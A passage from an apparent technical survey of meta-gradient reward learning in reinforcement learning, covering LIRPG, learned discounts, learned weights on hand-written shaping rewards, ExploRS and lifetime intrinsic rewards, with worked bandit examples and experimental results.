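where $p'$ is the probability of arm 1 after the update. At the start $\eta = 0$, so the first update leaves the policy unchanged. The meta-gradient is nevertheless $0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$, and it tells the outer loop to make arm 1 rewarding. The objective reward has reached the agent's reward without the policy ever training on it.

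Once arm 1 has a probability of 0.99, both factors are about 0.0099, and their product is about 0.0001, roughly 640 times smaller than at the start. The signal fades as the policy settles because a reward then has little influence on the policy, and a small change in the policy has little influence on the return. This is harmless if the agent has settled on the better arm, but the formula is symmetric, so the signal is just as faint when arm 1 has a probability of 0.01, which is when the agent most needs a better reward.

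The size of $\eta$ is also hard to interpret. The meta-gradient is positive for every value of $\eta$, so nothing special happens at $\eta = 1$, the amount that arm 1 really pays. What stops $\eta$ from growing is the fading signal. Let $\beta$ now stand for the outer loop's step size. For small steps, each iteration changes $\eta$ by about $\beta p^2(1-p)^2$ and $p$ by about $\eta p^2(1-p)^2$, which implies

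$$\eta^2 \approx 2\beta\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $\beta = 1$, the agent reaches $p = 0.99$ after about 120 updates, when $\eta$ is close to 1. With $\beta = 0.01$, it takes about 1,200 updates, and $\eta$ ends close to 0.1. Both agents learn the same policy from rewards that differ tenfold. Doubling $\eta$ while halving the inner step size would leave every policy update unchanged, as would adding the same constant to both arms' rewards. A learned reward of 0.1 therefore does not mean that the designer values the action at 0.1.

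The learned reward also does not help in this example. An agent trained directly on the objective reward reaches $p = 0.99$ in about 110 updates, because the bandit has no delay or difficult exploration for a better reward to offset.

### Tests on games and simulated robots

Zheng and colleagues first tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games, where the objective reward is the change in score, clipped to between −1 and 1. The agent was A2C, a standard algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together. A convolutional network took the last four screen images and gave each action a learned reward between −1 and 1, which limits the drift in scale seen in the bandit. Each iteration used five steps from each of 16 parallel games instead of whole episodes, and critics estimated the rest of the return. Each game had five runs of 50 million steps.

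The agents with a learned reward beat plain A2C on all 15 games. Scaled to human scores, the improvement was more than 10% on nine games, with a median of 14% and a range from 2% on Double Dunk to 189% on Up'n Down. The team also tried two hand-designed bonuses. A constant reward for staying alive did better than LIRPG on Space Invaders and Asterix and worse on the other 13 games. A bonus for reaching rarely visited screens matched LIRPG on Atlantis and did worse elsewhere.

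The comparison with plain A2C was uneven. For each game, the team tried six values of $w$ and four values of another coefficient, which balances the critic's loss against the reward's, and reported the best of the 24 combinations, while the baseline kept its default settings. Even if the learned reward did nothing, the best of 24 equally good settings would typically come out about two standard errors above their average. This could explain several of the smaller gains, though hardly the one on Up'n Down. The bonus for staying alive was tuned much less, with four values tried on two games. Another reviewer asked about the choice of games. The team had picked games on which A2C was known to do well but learn slowly, as many as its computers could handle, so the results provide little evidence about games where A2C fails outright.

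To examine the learned reward, Zheng and his co-authors took the reward and policy from the end of one good run per game, froze both, and recorded 100,000 steps of play. For most actions the reward varied widely from one moment to the next, so it was more than a fixed preference for certain actions. The agent also took actions with higher average reward more often, as one would expect of a policy trained partly on that reward, but this doesn't show which situations the reward responds to. The examples that Guo and colleagues gave for their Atari planner were more anecdotal but showed more about what the network had learned.

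The second set of tests used five simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine, with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) as the learning algorithm. The team made the objective reward harder to learn from by delivering the accumulated total only every 20 steps, while the learned reward still arrived at every step. Over ten runs of a million steps each, the learned reward improved on plain PPO for Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid, but did worse for Ant. The paper doesn't explain the failure on Ant, as a reviewer complained.

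The robot result is better evidence than the Atari result, even though it covers fewer tasks. LIRPG used the same settings for all five robots, and only the baseline that added a bonus for staying alive was tuned separately for each one. LIRPG still beat that baseline on four robots and roughly equalled it on HalfCheetah.

In a further experiment, the policy trained only on the learned reward, as in the bandit, so the objective reward could affect it only through $\eta$. Compared with training on both rewards combined, the results were similar on three of the five robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. The learned reward must have carried a good deal of information about the task, since a bonus for staying alive gives a robot no reason to move forward and could not have produced these results. However, the learned reward kept changing throughout the run and may have worked by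 steering this particular policy from one update to the next. The experiment therefore does not show that the final reward, if frozen, could train a new agent from scratch.

### How sparse can the objective reward be?

The delayed rewards were meant to imitate tasks where reward is rare, but Zhang, Stadie and Ba (2020) objected in *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem* that they do this poorly. A delayed reward still arrives on a regular schedule, while in a truly sparse task the agent usually gets nothing until it has made major progress. LIRPG can't do much in that case, because its meta-gradient has the objective return as a factor and so can't improve $\eta$ until the agent has found some objective reward. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) makes the same point and adds an exploration bonus to get the process started. A reward learned this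 way can spread known successes over earlier actions, but the agent has to reach its first success by other means.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the original LIRPG code on the standard MuJoCo tasks, where reward arrives at every step. It did not improve on PPO's final performance and was sometimes unstable. They were promoting a competing method and averaged only five runs for each curve, but the result fits the bounded-agent view of reward design. PPO already learns these tasks fairly well from the ordinary reward, so a learned reward has less to correct.

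Their analysis shows that LIRPG uses only part of the full effect of $\eta$ on the objective return. The full effect also includes the influence of earlier rewards on $\theta$, which LIRPG drops, and a direct effect if the policy takes $\eta$ as an input. Their own method uses only this direct effect. It feeds the weights of the reward network's last layer into the policy network, where they rescale and shift the final layer's activations. The outer loop can then send gradients to $\eta$ through the policy, without differentiating an update. On Hopper, this worked better than using all the terms together, perhaps because the other terms added noise. Across the tasks they tried, the method often learned more slowly than the other methods at first but finished ahead of both PPO and LIRPG.

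They also dealt with the arbitrary scale of learned rewards by penalizing any gap between the learned and objective returns over a stretch of experience. Even so, on Hopper and Walker2d the learned return was generally higher than the objective return during the first half of training, and later fell below it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the high early reward kept the policy from settling too soon. If so, it would have kept the agent in the range where, as in the bandit, a reward can still influence it.

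### Tuning the discount in the same way

The one-step meta-gradient does not require $\eta$ to describe a reward. In work done at the same time as LIRPG, Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, used it to tune two numbers in the formula for the return. One is the discount $\gamma$. The other is the bootstrapping parameter $\lambda$, which controls how far the return relies on rewards the agent actually received and how far on the critic's estimate $v$:

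$$G_t^{\lambda} = r_t + \gamma(1-\lambda)\, v(s_{t+1}) + \gamma\lambda\, G_{t+1}^{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the return is one reward plus the critic's estimate of the rest. With $\lambda = 1$, it uses received rewards for as long as they are available. Designers usually set $\lambda$ and the discount factor by hand. A low discount factor often speeds up early learning but can leave the agent too short-sighted later, so the best value may change during training.

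The agent updates $\theta$ on one sample of experience, using the current $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. The outer loop then scores the new policy on a different sample and differentiates that score through the update, as LIRPG does. Xu and colleagues compute the score with a separate, fixed reference discount $\gamma'$. If the score used the $\gamma$ being tuned, the outer loop could raise the score just by changing how reward is counted.

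In one small example, such a method learns a separate discount for each state while predicting future reward in a chain of ten states. Odd-numbered states give a reward of 0.1, and even-numbered ones give random noise that averages zero. The learned discounts were high in the informative states and low in the noisy ones, which cuts off the return before the noise can dominate it. On Atari, separate discounts for each state brought no clear benefit in early trials, so the main experiments tuned one discount for the whole game.

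These experiments used IMPALA, a large-scale actor-critic system, to train agents on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each. The scores below are medians across games, as a percentage of human performance. With "human starts", test games begin from positions that human players reached, and with "no-op starts", they begin with a random number of idle moves. The column headings give $\gamma'$ for agents that learn their discount and the fixed $\gamma$ for the others.

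| What the outer loop tunes | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | No-op starts, 0.99 | No-op starts, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 144.4% | 211.9% | 191.8% | 257.1% |
| $\lambda$ | 156.6% | 214.2% | 185.5% | 246.5% |
| $\gamma$ | 233.2% | 267.9% | 280.9% | 275.5% |
| $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ | 221.6% | 292.9% | 242.6% | 287.6% |

Most of the benefit came from tuning the discount. Tuning $\lambda$ alone made little difference and sometimes hurt. Xu and colleagues also tuned the baseline by hand, as the second column shows. Raising its discount from 0.99 to 0.995 produced about three quarters of the gain that the meta-gradient had achieved at 0.99, and learning the discount still improved on that. This comparison is fairer than the one in the LIRPG paper, which left the baseline untuned. It also suggests that a meta-gradient's advantage over a default setting can largely reflect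 a poor default.

The designer still has to choose a discount, $\gamma'$. Changing it from 0.99 to 0.995 raised the score of the agent that learned only $\gamma$ by about 35 points with human starts and lowered it by about 5 points with no-op starts.

When $\gamma$ changes, the critic's estimates go out of date, because they predict a return that the agent no longer uses. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the policy and the critic the current values of $\eta$ as an extra input. Without it, the median with human starts fell from 267.9% to 183%, worse than the hand-tuned baseline. A learned reward creates the same problem, since every change to $\eta$ changes the return that the critic must predict, but LIRPG does not give $\eta$ to the policy or the critic.

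Xu and colleagues also criticised LIRPG for using the same experience to update the policy and to score the update, since chance events then affect both factors of the meta-gradient. In the bandit without a critic, estimating both factors from a single pull gives 0.125 on average at the start, twice the correct value. Two independent pulls would remove the error, and a batch of $n$ pulls reduces it to $1/n$ of its size. Xu and colleagues' own system avoided the problem without additional data, because each trajectory could be used to test updates made on others. Zheng and colleagues pointed out a different advantage of LIRPG, which is that a reward that depends on state and action can express far more than one or two global numbers.

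### What came after 2018

Later agents have long since surpassed the 2018 Atari and MuJoCo scores, but later papers still use the derivation. *Beyond Exponentially Discounted Sum* (Wang, Ye and Liu, 2019) extends it from tuning $\gamma$ to learning a weight for each reward. A transformer network takes a whole trajectory as input and sets the weights, and it is trained with the same chain rule and importance-sampling correction as LIRPG. *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity* (2025) applies the chain rule to learned rewards for teams of agents. In *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), $\eta$ is a coefficient in the loss of an agent that learns from recorded data, and the outer loop evaluates each update on a separate batch, as Xu and colleagues recommended. *DRILL* (2026) uses the method to train a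 world model, a learned simulator in which the agent practises. The outer loop adjusts the simulator so that an update made on simulated experience raises the return in the target environment.

Other work has extended the horizon beyond a single update. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that differentiating through several updates can work better than differentiating through one, and *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* extended the horizon to the agent's whole lifetime. Outside reinforcement learning, *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a way to compute exact meta-gradients through thousands of training steps, for models with billions of parameters. It also found that these gradients are often unhelpful unless the training procedure is redesigned so that its outcome varies smoothly with $\eta$.

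Some recent work on language models keeps the two loops but avoids differentiating through an update. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026), a critic model comments on another model's first attempt at a problem and earns reward when the second attempt is correct. The critic's update treats the other model's parameters as fixed, so no gradient passes through a learning step. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the pair reached 46.6%, compared with 39.6% with a critic that did not learn.

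In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a small language model proposes a reward formula built from four hand-written checks, such as whether the agent succeeded and how sound its steps were early, midway and late in the task. A separate agent is trained with each formula, and its success rate on validation tasks becomes the language model's reward. On types of household task not seen in training, agents trained with the best formula succeeded 65.0% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the strongest hand-designed reward and 29.7% for a reward based on success alone. The gain in mathematics was much smaller, from 59.1% to 60.5% on one benchmark, but averaging the checks had lowered the score to 54.9%.

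Unlike LIRPG, this approach measures a reward's effect over a substantial stretch of training and produces a formula people can read. Each measurement requires a training run, which is practical only because the search is confined to combinations of checks that people have already written. Gradient methods can narrow the search in a similar way. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, lists LIRPG beside a 2020 method whose outer loop learns only how much weight to give a shaping reward.

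## Learning how far to trust hand-written shaping rewards

A shaping reward lets designers give an agent hints about how to do a task, but a hint can be wrong in some or all states. Potential-based shaping stops a bad hint from changing the optimal policy, but it makes little use of a good one when the agent learns by policy gradient. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, proved that a potential-based bonus leaves the expected update unchanged and can make updates noisier. The alternative is an outer loop that learns from results how much weight to give each hint.

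### Putting a weight on the hint

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, gave the agent the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z_\eta(s,a)\, f(s,a)$$

where $r$ is the objective reward, $f$ is the designer's hint and $z_\eta$ is a learned weight that can differ between states and actions. The policy maximises the return from $\tilde r$, while the outer loop chooses $\eta$ for the objective return $J$ alone:

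$$\max_\eta\; J(\theta^*(\eta)), \qquad \theta^*(\eta) = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

A weight of 1 takes the hint at face value, a weight of 0 ignores it, and a negative weight reverses it.

The one-step meta-gradient is the same as in LIRPG, with $z_\eta f$ replacing the learned reward. The derivative of the agent's reward is then $f\,\nabla_\eta z_\eta$, so the outer loop cannot change the reward in states where the hint is zero. Where the hint is nonzero, some weight can turn it into any reward (a hint of 0.1 with a weight of 50 gives a reward of 5). With a large network for $z_\eta$, the method can therefore learn almost as wide a range of rewards as LIRPG, and the hint serves more as a starting point than as a restriction.

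Hu and colleagues also tried two other ways to estimate the gradient. One feeds the weights into the policy as an extra input and differentiates through that input, much as Zhang and colleagues did with the reward network's last layer. The other carries the derivative of $\theta$ with respect to $\eta$ forward from update to update, so it includes the influence of earlier weights.

### What the outer loop does with a harmful hint

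The main test was cartpole, in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The objective reward is −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. A helpful shaping reward gave the agent 0.1 for pushing in the direction that straightens the pole. In the discrete version, plain PPO levelled off at about 170 steps, while every method that used the shaping reward got close to 200. The learned weights started at 1 and stayed positive. In the continuous version, they rose to between 1.5 and 1.8 for the two methods that use meta-gradients.

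The team then reversed the hint, so that it penalized the agent 0.1 for straightening the pole. Agents that added this hint directly to the objective reward never learned to balance. In the continuous version, the two meta-gradient methods reached about 180 steps, close to PPO without any hint, while the method that feeds the weights to the policy reached 130. In the discrete version, the meta-gradient methods did better than PPO without a hint, because the outer loop pushed the weights below zero and so turned the penalty back into a bonus for straightening the pole.

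In a follow-up, Hu and colleagues trained a new policy with the weights from this test. It learned much faster than before and ended up better than PPO without the hint. The learned reward could therefore train a fresh agent in this case, a possibility the LIRPG experiments had left untested, although the task was the same and the weights needed to encode little more than a change of sign.

An exactly reversed hint is still informative because flipping its sign recovers the original. Random hints, drawn from between −1 and 1, are harder to handle because flipping the sign doesn't make them useful. With random hints, the best method reached about 170 steps in the continuous version, and all three reached 150 in the discrete one. Learning the weights in the outer loop therefore worked better than adding the hints unweighted, but in the discrete version it fell short of the 170 steps that PPO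 reached with no hints.

More flexible weights can correct more kinds of error in a shaping reward, but they take more experience to learn. When the shaping reward was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, the agent learned better and faster with a single weight for the whole task than with any of the three methods. The single weight did worse when the shaping reward was helpful with the pole leaning right and harmful with it leaning left, because correcting that error requires weights that depend on the state.

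Gupta and colleagues made the reward more flexible still. Their method, BARFI, gives the agent

$$r_\eta(s,a) = \eta_1(s,a) + \eta_2(s)\, r(s,a) + \eta_3(s)\, f(s,a)$$

so it learns a weight for the objective reward as well, and a free term that owes nothing to either. It also learns the agent's discount, and the outer objective includes a small penalty on high discounts. Without some such preference, ignoring the hint can be as good a solution as using it, provided that the learner finds the optimum in the end. An agent that does well with a low discount must be getting useful feedback soon after each action, so the penalty favours rewards that supply it. BARFI computes its gradient by implicit differentiation, which treats the inner loop as having converged and works out how its end point moves with $\eta$.

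The team tested hints that rewarded the agent for copying a known policy, either a good one or a very poor one. On MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the second hint rewarded high speed, which is only loosely related to success.

| How the agent uses the hint | CartPole, good policy | CartPole, poor policy | MountainCar, good policy | MountainCar, high speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
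| Adds it to the objective reward | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Treats it as a potential | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Learns the weights (BARFI) | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Learning the weights reduced performance only slightly when the hint was good and rescued the agent when it was bad. The strange results in the second row have a fairly simple explanation. These hints depend on the action, so the potential does too, and the bonuses from step $t$ onwards add up to $-f(s_t,a_t)$. The agent is therefore penalized for each action the hint recommends, which is disastrous when the hint is good and ideal when it is bad. The standard guarantee covers only potentials that depend on the state alone, so these failures don't contradict it. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained on the objective reward alone, so it doesn't show whether any of the hints helped.

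In a grid world, BARFI again learned negative weights. The designer's reward gave 100 for reaching the goal and 50 for entering the central square, which can lead an agent to circle through the centre forever. Gupta et al. describe the outer loop as disregarding the bonus, but their map of the weights shows a penalty for entering the centre.

Both groups also tested shaping rewards that discouraged high torque. Hu and colleagues rewarded simulated robots for keeping their average torque below 0.25, a safety constraint taken from an earlier paper. On Hopper, the agents trained with meta-gradients first reduced their torque and then raised it again, and they earned far more objective reward than the other agents. Gupta and colleagues quadrupled the usual torque penalty for HalfCheetah, and only agents with learned weights made progress. Both results are successes by the standard of these experiments,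 but they also mean that a designer who cares about torque for its own sake must include it in the objective reward, because the outer loop will discard any shaping reward that lowers the objective reward.

The outer loop can judge a shaping reward only by objective reward. This works in cartpole, where every fall provides some, but in a task where success is rare, the agent may follow a bad shaping reward for a long time before getting any evidence against it. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) objects that the method of Hu and colleagues needs a useful shaping reward to begin with, and instead has a second learning agent build one from scratch. "Useful" is a little too strong, given the results with reversed shaping rewards, but the shaping reward does have to carry information.

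Other recent work changes how the weights are set or what data is used to choose them. *A Multi-Agent system for Multi-Objective constrained optimization* (2026) uses a separate agent to pick a short list of weights for objectives that people have already defined, so it doesn't need to differentiate through the inner learner. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the policy on one set of game levels and chooses the shaping reward by how well the policy scores on another, aiming for a policy that can handle levels it has never seen.

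### ExploRS, which needs only trajectories

ExploRS (Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping), from Rati Devidze's thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, uses no hints from the designer. The agent's reward is the objective reward plus a learned reward $r_\eta(s,a)$ and an exploration bonus. The bonus for a state shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits to it. The bonus is itself a kind of hint to go where the agent hasn't been, and its weight fades by a fixed formula instead of being learned.

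LIRPG has to differentiate the agent's own update, so it works only for policy-gradient agents. ExploRS differentiates a stand-in: an imaginary learner with a table of action preferences, which takes one policy-gradient step and judges each action by its immediate reward. The derivatives of the policy then drop out, leaving an update that uses recorded trajectories:

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta + \beta \sum_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(G_t^{\text{obj}} - V(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\eta \Big[ r_\eta(s_t,a_t) - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s_t)\, r_\eta(s_t,b) \Big]$$

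Here $G_t^{\text{obj}}$ is the objective return from step $t$, $V$ is a critic's estimate of it and $\beta$ is a step size. If an action led to a better return than expected, the update raises its learned reward relative to the other actions in that state. Suppose a state has two actions, each with probability 0.5, and the return after taking one of them is 0.2 higher than expected. If the learned reward is a table and $\beta = 1$, the reward for that action rises by $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, and the reward for the other falls by the same amount.

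The update needs the action probabilities but not the parameters that produce them, so it can be used with a Q-learner as well as a policy-gradient agent. However, it is no longer the meta-gradient of the actual agent. It shows how the reward should change for the stand-in, and experiments are needed to tell whether that change suits a real agent.

Devidze analysed a chain of states in which the agent starts $n_1$ steps to the left of the goal, with $n_2$ useless states behind it. The table shows how many time steps a simplified learner needs to find the optimal policy. The last column uses the chain from his experiments, with $n_1 = 20$ and $n_2 = 40$.

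| Added to the objective reward | Steps needed | In the experimental chain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | at least $2^{n_1-1}$ on average | 524,288 |
| Learned reward | at least $2^{n_1-1}$ on average | 524,288 |
| Exploration bonus | $n_1(n_1+n_2+2)$ | 1,240 |
| Both | at most $n_1+n_2+2$ | 62 |

The bonus gets the agent to its first success, which a learned reward cannot do alone. After that, the learned reward spares the agent from having to find the way again by exploring.

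The experiments support the same conclusion but are small. They cover a chain, a grid of four rooms and a line on which the agent has to fetch the right key out of ten. Some versions include a distractor that gives a reward of 0.01, compared with 1 for the goal in the chain. ExploRS beat all the alternatives in every version, and on the chain it did so with both Q-learning and a policy gradient. On the line with distractors, three methods that learned a reward without an exploration bonus did worse than no shaping, because they reinforced the small rewards the agent had already found. One of the three was an adaptation of LIRPG that does not compute its original meta-gradient, so this is weaker evidence against LIRPG itself.

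The thesis also contains two designs for a teacher who already knows the optimal policy. In ExpRD, the teacher computes the reward once, before training. This reward makes the optimal actions look better than the others at several depths of look-ahead, but it must keep the optimal policy optimal and be nonzero in only a few states. ExpAdaRD recomputes the reward as the learner's policy changes. In the four rooms and on the line, learning was faster with ExpAdaRD than with ExpRD, most clearly for a group of learners that started with different poor policies.

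A teacher like this doesn't need trials to find out whether a reward works, and it can guarantee that the reward preserves the optimal policy, which ExploRS cannot. But the teacher must already have a solution to the task, so the approach is only suited to training another learner or producing a reward that people can read.

### Two-level reward learning for language models

Evidence on language models is thin. The best-documented case is the method of Cheng and colleagues, in which a small model with half a billion parameters learns to write reward formulas from hand-written checks. The model writes eight formulas per round, and the team scored them on a fifth of the training data, which they withheld from the policies during the search.

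One experiment closely resembles the reversed hints in cartpole. It used grade-school math problems, with checks for the correct answer, the answer's formatting, step markers such as "Step 1", and whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the text. The team flipped the formatting check so that it penalized correct formatting, and the small model learned to give that check a negative coefficient.

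| Reward used to train the policy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 75.8% |
| Average of all four checks | 76.1% |
| Best formula from random search | 76.5% |
| Best formula from GPT-4o, shown earlier scores | 77.2% |
| Learned formula, formatting check flipped | 77.8% |
| Learned formula, formatting check removed | 78.4% |
| Learned formula, all four checks | 79.2% |

The outer loop still worked with the bad check included, but there is no sign that the check helped, because removing it worked at least as well. Each figure averages only three training runs, so differences of about a point mean little. The comparison with random search is more persuasive. Both methods started from the same untrained model, and over seven rounds the policies' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 78.3% with training but did not improve with random search.

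The log of one household-task run shows a more limited gain. Between the first and fourth rounds, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.87, but the best score rose only from 0.895 to 0.898. The small model had mostly learned to stop writing formulas that crashed or penalized success. When it wrote the same formula three times in one round, the scores were 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879, so a single training run can't distinguish good formulas from slightly better ones. Both formulas that had reached 0.898 by then subtract credit for sound steps late in the task, so it is risky to read a coefficient as a measure of how far to trust a check.

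A second version of the method picks a new formula for each stage of training. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science tasks, it raised success on familiar kinds of task from 47.7% to 98.2%, but on unfamiliar kinds only from 30.1% to 31.3%. The search also takes a lot of compute. The version with one fixed formula needed 40 to 128 training runs, which is feasible for policies of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters but would be hard to justify for a large model.

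Other work covers parts of the problem. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) spreads the reward for a whole answer over its tokens by weighting scores from methods that explain a model's output, and an outer search picks the weights. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm converges to a stationary point of the two-level problem, but in their language-model test they trained a small model to write happy tweets. *Taiji* (2026) adjusts the balance between two rewards for a recommendation model. Its stationary points are policies that cannot improve on one reward without losing on another, whereas the aim here is to learn which reward to trust.

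Rubrics, the lists of criteria that many teams now use to grade open-ended answers, seem well suited to learned weights. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) combines its criteria with a plain weighted average and leaves better methods to future work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tunes the prompt that generates its rubrics over seven rounds and 52 examples, scoring each prompt by how much higher its rubrics rate human writing than a model's. No policy trains on the rubrics during that search, so the score measures how well they distinguish the two kinds of writing, not whether training on them would improve a model's writing.

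## Rewards learned over whole training lifetimes and what they encode

LIRPG adjusts its reward during a single training run and looks only one policy update ahead, so the reward only has to help one policy at its current stage of training. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* makes the problem harder by requiring the same learned reward to train many agents, each starting from random weights on a newly drawn task. The outer loop optimizes the learned reward to increase the objective reward those agents collect over their lifetimes.

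### One reward for many agents

The policy network sees only the current state of a small grid, so anything it retains from earlier episodes has to be in its weights. The reward network is recurrent, which means that it carries a memory from step to step, and this memory lasts for the whole lifetime. Its input is the history $\tau_t$: every state, action and objective reward so far, with markers for where episodes ended. After each step it outputs a learned reward, and the policy trains on that reward alone:

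$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t G_t^{\eta}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad G_t^{\eta} = \sum_{i=t}^{\text{episode end}} \bar\gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_\eta(\tau_{i+1})$$

The inner discount $\bar\gamma$ is 0.9. The outer objective averages the objective return of a lifetime of $T$ steps over tasks and random initial policies:

$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0,\,\text{task}}\Big[ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t \Big]$$

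The outer loop updates $\eta$ after every five policy updates, using LIRPG's chain rule through all five. It evaluates each updated policy on the experience that follows, so it needs no importance-sampling correction and doesn't use the same sample to make and evaluate an update.

Training ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward parameters $\eta$ 200,000 times, using about 256 million steps of experience in the smallest grid worlds and about a billion in the largest. The learned reward was then evaluated by training new agents with it.

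### The lifetime value function

Five updates use between 20 and 80 steps of experience. The shortest lifetimes last up to 500 steps and the longest up to 500,000, far too many to differentiate through. A second recurrent network, the lifetime value function $V_\phi$, therefore estimates the objective reward still to come:

$$\hat G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^n V_\phi(\tau_{t+n})$$

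The meta-gradient uses $\hat G_t$ to measure how well things went after step $t$. Training also moves $V_\phi(\tau_t)$ towards $\hat G_t$, as with any critic.

An ordinary critic predicts the return for the rest of an episode under the current policy. The lifetime value function also covers later episodes, so it has to predict how much the agent will improve. It uses the agent's history to do this, since an agent that has already found a hidden goal has better prospects than one in the same cell that hasn't.

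This solves only part of the problem, because the outer loop now counts reward from beyond the five updates but still traces the influence of $\eta$ on the policy through only those five. The term "lifetime return" also overstates the horizon, since the outer discount is 0.99 per step and reward more than a few hundred steps away hardly counts. A few hundred steps cover dozens of episodes in the worlds with ten-step episodes, but may cover only a few in the largest world, where an unsuccessful episode takes 100 steps and a lifetime has 5,000 episodes.

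### What the reward came to encode in four grid worlds

In Empty Rooms, the agent starts in one of four connected rooms and has to find an invisible goal, which stays in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and moves between lifetimes. The learned reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found the goal, then favoured going straight back to it. Agents learned faster with this reward than with the objective reward or a bonus for rarely visited states. That bonus and a standard curiosity bonus also encouraged exploration, but they continued to do so after the agent had found the goal. The learned reward could stop encouraging exploration then because every lifetime in its training had exactly one goal.

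Random ABC is a single room with three objects. Reaching one ends the episode and gives a reward that stays fixed for a lifetime of 50 episodes. A's reward is drawn from the range −1 to 1, B's from −0.5 to 0, and C's from 0 to 0.5. The best plan is to avoid B, try A and C once each, and then always choose the better one. In a lifetime where A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, the learned reward favoured A in the first episode, whichever of A and C the agent had not yet tried in the second, and A in the third. It was negative for B throughout.

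Trying A is worthwhile even though its mean reward is zero. An agent that always goes to C averages 0.25 per episode, so trying A once loses 0.25 on average. But an agent that knows both values can choose the better one and average about 0.40 per episode, which makes up the loss within two more episodes. Over 50 episodes, ignoring the time it takes to learn to walk to the objects, trying both and then choosing the better one earns about 19 in total, compared with 12.5 for always choosing C.

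Key-Box puts the same three rewards in boxes that the agent can open only after picking up a key. The key is worth nothing, and everything changes place in each episode, which gives more than three billion possible states. Agents trained on the objective reward never learned to open a box, while those trained on the learned reward came close to the best exploration strategy. The agent needs the key first in every lifetime, so this is the kind of fact an outer loop can store in a reward, like the link between open boxes and food in the early brute-force searches.

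In Non-stationary ABC, A is worth 1 and C is worth −1, or the reverse, and the two values swap every 250 episodes. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward turned negative for the agent's current behavior, even though that behavior still earned the full objective reward. The policy became more random, and the agent adapted quickly after the swap.

The two-armed bandit suggests why this helps. The size of a policy-gradient step scales with $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 for an agent that picks its preferred arm 99% of the time and 0.16 for one that picks it 80% of the time. The less committed agent's policy therefore changes about sixteen times as fast. The penalty lowers reward before the swap but raises it by more afterwards. However, the swaps came at the same episodes in every lifetime, so the network may have learned only their timing, in which case the penalty would come at the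 wrong moment if the interval changed.

The learned reward was trained on hundreds of millions of steps of experience with similar tasks, while none of the baselines in these comparisons carried anything over from earlier lifetimes. What the reward contained is therefore more interesting than how quickly the agent learned with it.

### History, horizon and a rival with memory

One of two ablations gave the reward network only the current step instead of the history, and performance dropped in all four worlds. This makes sense because the policy has no memory of which objects the agent has tried, and without the history the reward network has none either.

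Optimizing the return of a single episode instead of the lifetime return hurt performance in Random ABC, Non-stationary ABC and Key-Box. If A is worth −0.6, the episode in which the agent discovers this has a poor return when considered alone, so the outer loop lowers the reward for trying A. Empty Rooms has no such conflict between exploration and single-episode return, presumably because its objective reward is never negative and the agent receives the reward for finding the goal in the same episode.

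Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, found a similar pattern in agents without a learned reward. In both studies, exploration always needed memory but only sometimes needed a long horizon. They trained a transformer, whose memory is the text of its recent actions and rewards, purely to maximise objective reward on tasks that repeat for several episodes. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, it scored 0.70 on a three-armed bandit. Cutting the memory from 1,024 tokens to 32 reduced this to about zero, and changing the task after every episode reduced it to 0.04. Shortening the horizon to ignore reward from later episodes made no appreciable difference on the bandit but lowered the score in a grid world from 0.67 to 0.41.

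A policy with memory was also the strongest alternative to the learned reward. RL² trains a recurrent policy over many lifetimes, with memory that persists across episodes, then applies it to new tasks without changing its weights. It improved faster than agents trained with the learned reward because it had already learned how to move around the grid and what to look for, whereas those agents began with random movements. They eventually caught up, and they outperformed MAML, which transfers initial policy weights chosen to adapt quickly.

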